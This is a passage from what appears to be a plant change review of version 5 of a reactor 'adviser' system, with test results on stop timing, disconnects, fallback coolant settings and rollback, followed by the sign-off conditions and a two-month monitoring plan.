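| Does the new version slow the process stop? | The slowest stop takes 26 s with the adviser off and 26 s with it under full load | Accept |
| Does the disconnect still work? | In 1 of 60 simulated disconnects, an old recommendation stays on the screen | The supplier corrects the fault; all 60 pass, and so do 3 on the plant |
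| Do the fallback settings still suit the process? | With the new material, 50% feed needs more cooling than before | Change the fallback coolant setting and test it |
| Can the plant go back? | An engineer restores version 4 in 12 minutes, with the reactor on its fallback controller | Keep version 4 for six months, under the new coolant limit |

The process engineer, the safety engineer and the operations manager sign the review and approve version 5 at A1 only, on two conditions. Nobody may install it while any part of the stop path is on bypass, and the operators must hear about the changes at the start of each shift in the first week. The safety engineer will check the log weekly for two months. If the temperature comes within 5 °C of the trip point more than twice in that time, the plant will disconnect the adviser and reopen the review.

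This work was worth doing, although the supplier may object that it is a lot for a routine update. Most of it took place on a simulator, and the two most serious findings, the faster raw material and the extra permission, were not in the supplier's description of the update.
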